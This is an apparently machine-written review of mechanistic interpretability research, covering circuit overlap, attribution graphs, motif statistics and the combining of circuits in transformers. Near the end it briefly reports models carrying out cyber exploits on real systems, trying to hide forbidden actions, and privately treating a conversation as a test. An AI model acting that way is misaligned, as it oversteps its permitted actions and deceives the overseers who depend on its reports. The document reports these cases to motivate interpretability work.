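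*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured the overlap between tasks with less in common. It extracted circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models. With a refined version of edge attribution patching, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the method changed the circuits more than changing the task did, since the circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

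Ablating the circuit for a different task hurt accuracy on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with the first method and 5.4 with the second. Most of the overlap between circuits was in MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers and three of them attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text.

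Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani ablated the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

This objection applies less directly to Merullo and colleagues, who counted only heads, checked what those heads did in each task, and changed some of them to see how the others responded. But an overlap score alone can't show whether two tasks share an algorithm or only use parts that every task needs.

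By contrast, circuits of single MLP neurons had almost no neurons in common across unrelated tasks, and ablating a task's own circuit lowered performance by about 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's. However, the neurons also varied between prompts for the same task. Those that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical prompt. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons. Reuse is therefore easier to find among large components, which do many things, than among small ones, which vary even within a task.

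Repeated searches for a single task also find different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits found on different groups of inputs overlapped about as much as circuits found on new samples from the same group. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared the top 5% of connections for different versions of a task's prompts and found average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66. An overlap of 0.5 between two tasks might therefore be about as high as the method allows, even if both use the same mechanism.

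### Can one task's circuit do another task?

Another test, called cross-task faithfulness, measures how well the circuit for task A does task B. The researcher runs the network on a prompt for task B and replaces the value of every connection outside A's circuit with its value from an altered prompt. If the network still gives B's answer, A's circuit contains most of what B needs.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compares the circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half the tasks involve the form of language, such as grammar, and half involve using language for something else, such as reasoning. The circuits for the two groups overlapped little, but circuits for different form tasks also overlapped little with each other. On cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs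 another, circuits did better on tasks from their own group than on tasks from the other group.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) found a similar division between language and arithmetic. Models used similar circuits to calculate an expression in numerals and the same expression in words. But they used different circuits to calculate an expression and to spell it out, even though both prompts contained the same expression, so the circuit depended more on the task than on the vocabulary. The paper also compared two parsing tasks designed to resemble each other. In one, the model had to identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it had to identify the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. Neither task's circuit could do the other task.

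Two tasks may share a mechanism even if their circuits overlap little. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few connections may matter greatly to several tasks, but an overlap score counts all connections equally. Cross-task faithfulness also depends on circuit size. When every circuit contained 2.5% of the connections, the circuit for spelling out an expression in Llama-3.1-8B could also do the calculation reasonably well. In Qwen3-8B, the researchers tried circuits only as large as each task required, and the spelling circuits then transferred less. The fixed size had probably added connections that spelling didn't need.

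Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, argue that a test of reuse must keep the same heads across tasks. Choosing new heads for each task would instead test whether some small set can always be found. They gave Pythia-410M sequences containing two symbols in different numbers and measured how the counts changed its preference between two answer words. Ablating between one and 12 heads, depending on the order of the symbols, removed 65.5–91.6% of this effect. They then kept each set of heads fixed and tried 256 pairs of answer words in each of four orders. Only 6% of these 1,024 combinations met their thresholds for strong reuse, although many others may have had weaker effects.

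The researchers also tested whether the heads mattered for ordinary language. They gave the model 16 reports, such as statements that an item was open or closed, and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating eight heads selected using only symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 15.2 points for heads selected on the reports themselves and 0.8 for random heads. This is partial reuse, but Li and colleagues point out that the heads may either weigh the evidence or only help to write "yes" or "no". The same uncertainty applies to the mover heads in the capitals task.

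### The same task in other words

Wang and colleagues' algorithm should fail when both names occur twice, as in "John and Mary went out. Mary was happy. John gave a drink to", because it rules out repeated names and would have none left to output. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 small still scored "Mary" above "John" on such prompts, though the lead fell from 3.48 to 2.12. With a third "Mary", the lead was 1.23. The 26-head circuit by itself did better than the whole network, with leads of 2.72 on the first kind of prompt and 3.17 on the second.

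Nainani and colleagues traced this odd result to the way researchers test circuits. The test averages everything outside the circuit, which removes the duplicate-token heads' input from every token except the second "John". This points the circuit to the name it should avoid, whereas in the intact network these heads also respond to the repeated "Mary".

The researchers then searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. The new circuits added only ten connections from the second "Mary" and, in the longer prompts, ten more from the third. Their connections overlapped with the original circuit's by 92% and 85%, and they kept 77% and 78% of the model's lead. GPT-2 small therefore reuses the heads on these prompts, but the three-step algorithm can't be a full description of what they do. L2H2, which attends mostly to whichever name came first, may be part of the explanation.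 The model does better when the right name comes first.

Rewording a problem can also make a model fail. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same additions and subtractions in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for numerals, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. For each format, they selected the 1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer. The average overlap with the numeral neurons was also highest for English (0.145), followed by Spanish (0.078) and Italian (0.069).

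These overlaps are larger than they look. When two sets of equal size overlap by 0.145, about a quarter of the neurons in each are also in the other, while random sets of this size would overlap by only 0.005. Kisako and colleagues found similar circuits for numerals and English number words, but they compared connections between whole heads and MLP layers, not neurons, so the two results are compatible.

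Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the correlation for Italian (0.47) was not statistically significant. There were only 13 models, and some other property of a model might increase both its overlap and its accuracy. Comparing problems within one model avoids this second difficulty. In 12 models for English, 11 for Spanish and nine for Italian, the model relied significantly more on its numeral neurons for problems it solved than for those it got wrong. Accuracy was close to zero when a model barely used these neurons, but heavy use did not guarantee a right answer.

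A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted success at least as well as use of the numeral neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. It accounted for 11.9% of the variation in success in English, compared with 11.0% for the neurons, and was clearly better in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues also note that their method identifies which neurons matter but not what they compute.

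### Other languages and further training

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) summarizes earlier research, which found that multilingual models use the same circuits for grammar that languages share and separate components for grammar specific to one language. Wilam looked for something similar in two models trained to write code, using seven pairs of equivalent constructs in Python and Rust. For each construct, such as a loop, Wilam selected the neurons that were active across many prompts containing it. One model used some of the same neurons in both languages for six of the seven pairs, and the other did so for all seven. The overlap was almost twice as large in one model as in the other.

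Neurons being active in both languages is weaker evidence of reuse than an ablation that affects both. In one of the models, almost every neuron in the late layers counted as active, so some overlap there was inevitable. Wilam also ran ablations to check that the selected neurons matter, but a neuron can matter in each language without having the same function in both.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, could reuse the model's old parts or build new ones. The evidence so far covers single skills. Retrieval heads stay the same when developers train a model further. In *Fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning strengthens the parts a model already uses for entity tracking, which means keeping track of people or objects in a text. In both cases the base model already had the relevant parts,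 so these results don't show whether fine-tuning on an unfamiliar task would also reuse old parts.

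## Which patterns recur when circuits are traced feature by feature?

Attention heads are convenient units because every transformer is already divided into them. But most heads do several unrelated things, so a head that appears in two circuits may not do the same thing in both. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore looked for smaller units. Neurons are smaller, but many respond to mixtures of unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to extract features and traced the connections between them. For each prompt, their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features raised or lowered one another's activity as the model computed its next token.

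### How to build an attribution graph

The second network is a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity, whereas a transcoder imitates a layer's computation. Given what goes into an MLP layer, it has to reproduce what comes out, with only a few features active at a time. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If x is the stream's vector at a layer and W_enc is the matrix of reading weights, then

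feature activations = JumpReLU(W_enc · x)

JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training reduces the imitation error and penalises active features, which keeps their number small.

A replacement model uses the features in place of the MLP layers. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, since those are easy to match.

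A replacement that matches the original model's output half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between the original's MLP outputs and the replacement's, and they freeze the attention weights at the original's values. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output only because they built it to, and it may still work differently inside.

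With attention frozen, one feature affects a later one in a simple way:

edge = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose one earlier feature has activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 to the later feature, and another has activation 2 and a weight of −0.4. The edges are 1.5 and −0.8, so the later feature receives 0.7 and becomes active if its threshold is below 0.7.

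Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes remain, so the researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes". In one prompt, three features for the word "digital" responded to different spellings and contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered there. The researchers group features by hand because no automatic method they tried covered all the cases.

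The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features inside the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced software for building such graphs and linked it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse them.

### From Dallas to Austin

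*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5, using 30 million features. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could do this in two steps, first identifying Texas and then its capital, or it could use a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

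The graph contains both a path from Dallas to Austin through Texas and a direct path that skips it. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which raise the logits of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, and both also raise the logit of "Austin" directly. The Dallas features also have direct positive edges to the Austin features.

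Inhibiting the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

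This swap is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so whatever the shortcut contributed to "Austin" was too weak to prevent the change. But the experiment doesn't measure how much each route contributes in the unaltered model, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into this circuit. The connection from place to capital may therefore be partly specific to US states, and a table entry for "look up a capital" would have to record that.

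The method holds features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects within those layers match the graph automatically and are weaker evidence than they seem. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### The patterns Lindsey and colleagues report

The Dallas graph contains a feedforward loop, a wiring pattern in which A influences C both directly and through B. Here A is Dallas, B is Texas and C is Austin. The loop is coherent if both routes push C in the same direction. Lindsey and colleagues often saw such converging routes, and they note that the biologist Uri Alon had described the same motif in living cells.

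They also found that a model usually runs several different mechanisms at once. On a prompt about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, one route went from the name to basketball, while another went from the word "sport" to sports in general. Claude Haiku 3.5 also used several routes to add 36 and 59, one for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. The answer, 95, fits both. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which is about the right size and has the last digit of 9 + 9. The match with 9 + 9 may be a coincidence, though, because inhibiting the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

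In another pattern, some features are active by default and others suppress them. Features tied to the model's role as an assistant activate a group of "can't answer the question" features, and features for well-known people or questions with known answers suppress that group. This looks different from the inhibition between left- and right-facing dog detectors in InceptionV1, where neither side is active by default.

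Late layers often contain features that become active just before a likely token and lower its logit. One, for example, lowers the logit of "Austin" when it is the likely next token. Their effect resembles that of copy-suppression heads. The researchers suspect that these features regulate confidence, but they don't know why there are so many.

In addition, one pattern follows from the arithmetic of a single feature. Suppose a feature should be active whenever two copied digits sum to 5, and so for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its input is a contribution from the first digit plus a contribution from the second. Write f(1, 4) for its input on 1 + 4, measured from the threshold. Then

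f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides add up the same four contributions. If the left side is positive, at least one term on the right must be positive too, so the feature is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. No feature can therefore respond to exactly the right sums in one step. There has to be a layer of features in between for particular combinations, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", and Ameisen and colleagues found such features. This is a small example of what the periodic table is supposed to offer, a reason to expect one kind of part wherever another kind occurs, although here the researchers give the reason for features they had already found.

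### Counting motifs

Lindsey and colleagues noticed these patterns while reading graphs, and people notice familiar shapes easily. Biologists have a way to check. In 2002, a group that included Uri Alon searched networks of interacting genes for small wiring patterns that occurred more often than chance would explain. The method counts every group of three connected nodes, sorts the groups by the direction of their connections, and repeats the count on random graphs in which each node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections. The result for each pattern is a Z-score:

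Z = (count in the real network − average count in random graphs) / standard deviation across random graphs

If a network has 1,200 feedforward loops and its random counterparts have 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 40, then the pattern's Z-score is 5. A pattern with a high Z-score is called a network motif. In gene networks, a coherent feedforward loop, in which A activates B and both activate C, can filter out brief signals. If C needs both A and B, and B takes time to build up, a brief pulse of A does not activate C.

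A 2026 study counted small connection patterns in 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia, each with 24 to 433 nodes. Feedforward loops were more common than in random graphs in all 99, with an average Z-score of 25.7. Chains, in which A influences B and B influences C, were more common than in random graphs in 97% of them. The overall profile varied little between types of task, from arithmetic to creative writing.

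However, attribution graphs would contain many feedforward loops even if training did not favor them. If three features are all connected to one another, the three connections can point in eight ways. Six give a feedforward loop and two give a cycle, in which A influences B, B influences C and C influences A. Information in a transformer flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so cycles are impossible and all such triples are feedforward loops. This alone makes feedforward loops a third more common than they would be if the connections pointed in random directions.

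Pruning also makes feedforward loops more common, because it keeps well-connected nodes. One of the 99 graphs had 69 nodes and 876 edges, about 37% of the number possible if edges can only point forward. Placing that many forward edges at random would produce about 2,700 feedforward loops. Residual streams also make it easy for connections to skip layers, and features that write to many layers make it easier still.

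The random graphs were supposed to allow for the direction of flow by keeping every edge pointing from earlier to later layers. But in the same analysis, cycles and two-way connections were far rarer in the real graphs than in the random ones. Random graphs that met this constraint would have no cycles or two-way connections, so at least some of them must not have met it. Part of the excess of feedforward loops therefore only reflects the fact that transformers have layers. The leading pattern also depended on the type of feature used to build the graphs. On 21 prompts to one Claude model, feedforward loops led in every graph built with features that write to a single layer, while chains narrowly led in 13 of the 21 built with features that write to many layers.

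So the count doesn't show that language models learn the feedforward loop. A fairer comparison might prune graphs from an untrained network in the same way. It would also help to know what the loops do. A transformer processes each token in one pass, so a loop can't filter out brief pulses as it does in a cell. Depending on the threshold at C, the two routes could form an AND gate, an OR gate or a plain sum, and the wiring diagram alone doesn't distinguish them. *Functional building blocks of neural networks* reports that the mix of three-node patterns can make recurrent networks, whose connections form cycles, more robust or more flexible. The researchers built the patterns into those networks, so the result isn't evidence about which patterns training produces.

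### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from the successes. They say that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

The largest gap is attention. Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph records what a head copied but not why the head attended where it did. In one example, the research model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traced D, A and G to the last three words of the name, but "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph can't show. Graphs would leave out much of what earlier research found for the same reason. For example, an induction head's useful step is matching the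 current token to an earlier copy, but a graph would include only the copying that follows.

The error nodes are another gap, since nobody can interpret them and they have no incoming edges. The features also depend on the network that extracts them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results. A single mechanism can look like two if the transcoder splits a feature differently on different prompts.

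Finally, each graph covers one prompt. A catalogue needs connections that hold across prompts, and Ameisen and colleagues tried to find these by calculating the weight between each pair of features directly. The features share the residual stream, so almost all of them have some connection, including pairs that are never active together. For one feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections made no sense. The researchers then reweighted each connection by how often the two features occur together:

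adjusted weight = weight × (average of the two activations multiplied) / (average activation of the later feature)

More of the top connections made sense after the adjustment. But the adjustment also moved up some connections whose original weights were tiny, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together, not only on the weights.

### Tidier networks, or tidier neurons?

Researchers can train a network to be easier to interpret instead of trying to interpret a finished one. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small transformers trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They gave the models simple tasks based on Python code and, for each task, removed every part of the model it didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

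One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening mark. One responds to any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit still does this task when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at it without the circuit. In the terms used for heads, the first neuron supplies the key and the second the value, so the circuit uses K- and V-composition, and a person can read this off the weights.

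At a given size, a model with fewer nonzero weights predicts text less well. Larger models ease this trade-off between capability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and current commercial models are far larger. Training also pushes these sparse models to keep their circuits simple, so the circuits may differ from those in ordinary models.

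In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the InceptionV1 catalogue and is now at the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary networks may not need such treatment. Cammarata says researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The main example of superposition in a circuit was the car signal that seemed to spread over dog neurons in InceptionV1, but Cammarata says nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons. Cammarata also retrained the network with changes to its design but the same size and data, and the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

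For language models, the evidence is preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata's essay attributes most apparent mixtures of jobs to neurons that grow related offshoots during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

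The significance of the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the definition too loose and thought several of the examples still mixed unrelated things. An earlier OpenAI project rated only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the newsletter writer thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Cammarata also acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on where the threshold is set.

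A catalogue of neurons would at least give two teams studying the same network the same starting list. Ameisen and colleagues prefer transcoder features, but they say their method also gives useful results with neurons. Neither choice settles whether separately trained networks have matching units.

### The case for starting from the top

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that trying to explain models part by part was misguided. In their view, a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and a description of all its parts would be too long for anyone to understand. They recommended a top-down approach that starts with behaviour and patterns of activity across many neurons, and goes into finer detail only where that helps.

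Lindsey and colleagues argued for working from the bottom up in March 2025, before Hendrycks and Hiscott's article appeared, because training can produce mechanisms nobody expects and a researcher who starts with a hypothesis will test only what they have already imagined. Some of their own findings surprised them. They had expected the model to choose a couplet's rhyme at the end of the second line, but features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active before that line began. They admit that they didn't record their predictions in advance, so the surprise is a subjective judgement. They also say that, once a graph exists, an experienced reader can often spot its key mechanisms within ten minutes, and that top-down methods complement theirs.

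This is a good argument for using graphs to find hypotheses. It is a weaker argument for using them to explain a whole model, since a method that gives insight on a quarter of prompts, one at a time, would leave most of the model unexplained. A catalogue of common parts would not have to cover everything, but its entries would have to recur often enough to save work.

The large laboratories have since moved towards more immediate uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026 with *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its long-term agenda had been to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours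 research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gives reasons that have little to do with whether circuits recur. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their outputs may no longer reveal what they are doing. Models have also carried out cyber exploits against real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team needs to investigate why.

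The team's tools now include the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model learns to turn a vector from the residual stream into a text description, and another copy learns to rebuild the vector from that text. The more accurate the rebuilt vector, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented a conversation as a test without stating this in its output. Such a description can show what information is present at one point in a model, but not which parts put it there or how those parts are connected.

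## Can circuits found separately be combined on purpose?

Training had already connected the circuits described so far when researchers found them. Someone who knew the rules for joining circuits should also be able to connect ones that training had not. Researchers have tried this with circuits they wrote by hand, which fit together reliably, and with circuits they cut out of trained networks, where the results are much less clear.

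### Writing a circuit as a program

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Its "select" operation compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. "Aggregate" then averages some value over the marked positions. Together they act as one attention head, with select corresponding to the QK matrix and aggregate to the OV matrix. Every other operation applies to each position separately, like an MLP layer.

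This RASP program reverses a string:

```
everyone = select(1, 1, ==)
n = 1 / aggregate(everyone, 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
mirror = select(indices, n - 1 - indices, ==)
output = aggregate(mirror, tokens)
```

Here "indices" stands for each token's position, counting from zero. The first two lines find the length of the string, n. Each position averages a marker that is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else, which gives 1/n, and the program inverts the result. The third line matches each position with the one equally far from the other end, and the last line copies the token from there. For the string "hey" the steps are:

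| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | h | e | y |
| Marker | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Written by the first head | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Computed by the MLP layer: n − 1 − position | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Copied by the second head | y | e | h |

The program becomes two layers with one head each. What the first head writes ends up, after some arithmetic in the MLP layer, in the second head's query, so this is Q-composition. (RASP describes transformers whose heads can also attend to later tokens, unlike those in GPT-2.)

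Weiss and colleagues then trained transformers of this size to reverse strings, without showing them the program. The best of four reached 99.99% accuracy. Its second head attended just as the program specifies, but its first head seemed to find the length differently, by favouring the last position. Transformers with only one layer averaged 23.1% accuracy with one head and 41.2% with two.

For sorting, by contrast, the handwritten program needs two layers, but single-layer transformers got 99.0% right. The alphabet was small, so one head could count how often each symbol occurred, and each position could work out its own output from the counts. A handwritten program shows that a certain size is enough for a task, but training may find a smaller solution with different wiring.

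### From program to weights

RASP's own tools work out how many layers and heads a program needs, but they don't produce the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, described a compiler that does. It takes six steps:

1. Trace the program into a graph of operations.
2. Work out the values that each variable could take.
3. Turn each operation into a block. A select becomes a QK matrix, its aggregate becomes an OV matrix, and any other operation becomes an MLP block, often a lookup table.
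4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after those it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable.
6. Write out the weights.

The fifth step makes joining easy. A block that needs the length of the string reads the directions reserved for the length, and nothing else in the stream can disturb it. One program in the paper sorts distinct numbers. For each number, a head and an MLP layer count how many numbers are no larger, which gives its place in the sorted list, and a second head moves it there. The sorting and reversing programs end in the same way, except that the computed place enters the second head's key in sorting and its query in reversing. A programmer can therefore reuse most of one program to write the other.

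Reserving separate directions for each part takes many dimensions. A program that finds what fraction of the tokens so far are "x" needs 14 dimensions, 12 of them for the input. When Mondorf and colleagues compiled programs for strings of four symbols, reversing a string took 37 dimensions and swapping its first and last symbols took 74. Lindner and colleagues tried to reduce the number of dimensions by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream, with all other weights fixed. The compressed models dropped features that the program didn't need and stored less important ones in superposition. The parts are therefore guaranteed not to interfere with one another only if the model has enough dimensions to keep them separate.

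Rousell's *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* presents TLang, a language that is closer to real models. It handles rotary position encoding and lets the user choose each feature's direction, including directions that interfere. Rousell wrote idealised versions of the induction circuit and the circuit for sentences with two names, and compiled both into working weights. On a text of the form A B A, the previous-token head's mark for A was 1.03 at the B, and the marks for other tokens were about −0.04.

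Writing the circuits out this way also shows how much the usual descriptions omit. For example, saying that a head copies a name doesn't explain how it recognises names. Rousell cites a careful test in which the usual two-step account of induction explained only 35% of an induction head's benefit on highly repetitive text, partly because the account left out other heads that feed into the induction head.

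### Joining masks from a trained network

A trained network has no reserved directions that a person can look up. Mondorf and colleagues therefore tried to combine circuits without knowing how they work inside. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters, made of an encoder and a decoder with six layers each, on ten operations that edit strings. Six of these work on a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
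|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

The other four join two strings or delete one of them. The training data included each operation alone and in combination with others, and every prompt names the operation. The trained network got 94–100% right on the six operations in the table and 83–100% on the rest.

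The researchers then froze the network and learned one mask per operation, covering each number that an attention or MLP layer outputs. They replaced each number outside the mask with its average value for that operation. Copy had the smallest circuit, and the operation that puts the second string before the first had the largest, with 39% of all activations.

Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30, more than the roughly 0.11 expected from two random masks that each keep 20% of the activations. Some of this overlap may arise only because the circuits favor the same parts of the network. For example, the copy circuit keeps much of the decoder's attention to the encoder and almost none of the decoder's MLP layers, and any two circuits with that preference would overlap more than random masks.

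Overlap between two circuits was also a poor predictor of whether one could do the other's task. Among the six circuits, those for reverse, swap and shift overlapped most, at 0.36 to 0.42, but the swap circuit reversed only 27% of strings correctly and the reverse circuit swapped only 1%. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could all copy, but the copy circuit could not do their tasks, as would be expected if copying were a component of the other three.

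To combine two circuits, Mondorf and colleagues took the union of their masks, which keeps every activation that either mask keeps. Here are some of the results, as the share of strings each version got exactly right:

| Circuits joined | Task | First alone | Second alone | Union | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | 6% | 0% | 78% | 99.9% |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
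| Swap and reverse | Shift | 7% | 0% | 33% | 99.2% |
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% | 98.9% |
| Swap and repeat | Reverse | 27% | 12% | 56% | 98.9% |
| Swap and repeat | Repeat | 0% | 86% | 0% | 94.3% |
| Reverse and echo | Echo | 0% | 93% | 6% | 99.9% |

The union of repeat and reverse is the most striking case, because it can echo and neither circuit can alone. But the last column shows that the whole network could already echo almost perfectly, and the prompt still contained the word "echo". The union therefore recovered an ability that the masks had removed, rather than creating a new one. Keeping more of a network should sometimes restore its abilities, whichever activations are added. Comparing the union with the repeat circuit plus an equal number of randomly chosen activations would show how much of the 78% depends on the reverse circuit.

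Joining circuits also destroyed abilities. The union of swap and repeat could no longer repeat at all, and the union of reverse and echo echoed only 6% of strings, down from 93%. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding a second circuit moves the first one's activity towards the second's, which can help with a third task while harming the original two. This explanation fits the table, but it doesn't predict which task will improve.

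### Why a union is not one function after another

In ordinary programming, combining "echo" and "reverse" means running one on the output of the other, and the order matters. Echoing A B C gives A B C C, and reversing that gives C C B A. Reversing first gives C B A, and echoing that gives C B A A.

A union of masks has no order, because an activation belongs to it if it belongs to either mask. When everything outside the masks is set to zero, the two possible unions are identical, so the same mask would have to produce both C C B A and C B A A. When the removed activations are replaced with averages instead, the unions differ, but only because Mondorf and colleagues use the averages of whichever circuit is named first, which has nothing to do with which operation should come first.

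The results in the table support this too. If joining the repeat and reverse circuits meant running one after the other, A B C would become C B A C B A. Instead, the joined circuit learned to turn A B C into A B C C.

This is because both circuits come from the same layers of the same network and take the prompt as input, and nothing routes the echo circuit's output to the place where the reverse circuit reads its input string. The decoder also writes its answer one token at a time, so the full echoed string doesn't exist until the network has finished. A person could run the echo circuit, paste its answer into a new prompt and run the reverse circuit on that, but then the person would be connecting the circuits. In the maximum circuit and in Tracr's programs, by contrast, the second part reads the number that the first part writes.

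### Two grammar circuits in GPT-2

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, joined circuits from GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary text. Their method, DiscoGP, learns one mask over the individual weights and another over the connections between heads and MLP layers. Training adjusts both masks so that the circuit gives the same answer as the full network, the rest of the network does no better than chance, and the circuit is as small as possible. Everything outside the circuit is set to zero, which is a harder test than replacing it with averages because the circuit has to work alone. They call a circuit that passes this test a sheaf.

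The experiments used six tasks on grammatical agreement. In one, the model has to prefer "Raymond is selling this sketch" to "Raymond is selling this sketches". The circuits were small. The one for agreement between a pronoun such as "herself" and the gender of a name used 1.58% of the weights and 3.88% of the connections, and reached 98.5% accuracy.

Yu and colleagues then took the union of each pair of circuits and tested it on both tasks. Accuracy ranged from 80.3% to 100%, where guessing would give 50%. The average was about 93%, compared with 97% for the separate circuits. The lowest accuracy came from joining a circuit for agreement in number ("themselves" against "herself") with one for irregular nouns, which reduced accuracy on the agreement task from 100% to 80.3%. Some unions did better than the original circuit. For example, adding either pronoun circuit raised accuracy on a noun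 task from 94.7% to 99.7%.

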